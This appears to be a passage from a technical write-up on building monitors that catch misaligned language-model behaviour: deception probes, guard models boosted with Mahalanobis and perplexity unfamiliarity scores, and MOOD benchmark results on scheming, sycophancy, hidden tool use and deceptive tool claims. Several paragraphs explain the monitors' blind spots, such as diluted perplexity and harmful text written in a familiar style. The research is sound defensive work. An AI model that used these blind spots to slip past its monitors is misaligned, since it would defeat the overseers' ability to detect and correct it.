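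Finding the right components without labels is harder. The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap to the labelled search on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors also found sandbagging nearly impossible to detect when trained on other lies. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one training dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got much higher scores on similar tests with a 70-billion-parameter model and different training data, so component selection may matter less for stronger probes.

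A builder could instead train a separate probe for each kind of deception. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to the type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure comes from picking the best match after seeing the results, so it is the most an operator who has to choose in advance could gain.

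### Adding an unfamiliarity score to a guard model

An unfamiliarity score measures how far a conversation is from the monitor's training data, whether or not it looks harmful. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on the MOOD benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations to be sure the seven types of failure in the tests were new to the models.

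One of their scores is the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers recorded a model's activations on safe training conversations and calculated their average μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they vary. The distance of a new conversation with activations z is

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This works like counting standard deviations. If safe conversations vary by 1 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a difference of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and as 5 in the second. The other main score is perplexity, from a pretrained model that the researchers had fine-tuned on whole safe conversations. The monitor adds the unfamiliarity score to the guard's own score:

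total = guard score + λ · unfamiliarity

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce the catch rate on familiar harmful conversations at a 1% false alarm rate. As a made-up example, suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 2. A strange conversation with the same guard score and a distance of 95 gets 5.5, so the monitor flags it even though the guard rates it as safe.

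The table shows the share of conversations that monitors built on Gemma 2 9B caught. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Type of failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
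| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

In the paper's main result, the average rose from 39% to 45%. That average includes familiar harmful conversations, which the guard already caught 91% of the time. Over the seven new types alone, the average rose from 31% to 39%. Nearly all of that gain came from four types, and the monitors still missed almost every case of the other three. With the larger Gemma 2 27B, adding both scores raised the paper's average by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues think poor training settings may be the reason.

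More varied training data was not a reliable alternative. The researchers trained guards on six of the seven new types and tested them on the seventh. For hidden tool use and scheming, this helped more than similarities between the test sets could explain, but for most of the other types it did not.

Flagging unfamiliar text can also flag harmless text. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the safe examples that define "familiar", the rate fell to 7.6% and the monitor caught as many failures as before.

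The tuned model's ordinary answers could be as unfamiliar as Swahili to a monitor built on base-model text. If the whole style is new, a high unfamiliarity score is weak evidence of harm. The Swahili result suggests that adding some of the tuned model's harmless outputs to the familiar examples could be an easy remedy. A person should check them first, because any harmful outputs among them would also count as familiar.

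Measuring Mahalanobis distance on the guard's own activations raised the paper's average from 38.8% to 44.8%, while using the original pretrained model's activations raised it only to 39.4%. The guard's activations probably work better because its training had already separated safe from unsafe conversations.

### When a base model measures the perplexity of tuned text

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their perplexity model on safe conversations before using it. A raw base model could be misleading, because text from tuned models often has lower perplexity than human text. In RAID, for example, text from Mistral's chat version had a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 9.1 for human text. A monitor that treats high perplexity as a warning would then rate the tuned model's output as more familiar than human writing, even if the monitor's builder had never seen any of it.

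Because this baseline is so low, harmful outputs could go undetected. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so 4.3 corresponds to 1.46 nats and 9.1 to 2.21. Suppose most of a tuned answer averages 1.46 nats per token, but it contains a very surprising harmful passage that averages 5. The passage would have to make up about a fifth of the answer before the whole answer was as surprising as average human text. A threshold set to flag only the most surprising 1% of human texts would be higher still. In MOOD, averaging over the whole conversation similarly diluted the signal when only a few tokens were unusual, as in the cases of deception about tools.

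Headings, bullet points and chat markers that are rare in pretraining text may raise perplexity, so harmless answers with heavy formatting could also cause false alarms. Flagging unusually low perplexity as well would not help, because it would flag most of the tuned model's ordinary output.

Using the tuned model to score its own outputs corrects for its style, but harmful answers it produces readily will also have low perplexity, because a model mostly writes text to which it assigns high probability. A separate model fine-tuned on the tuned model's safe outputs works better because it learns the new style without learning the harmful answers. It would still miss harmful text written in the same style with equally predictable words.
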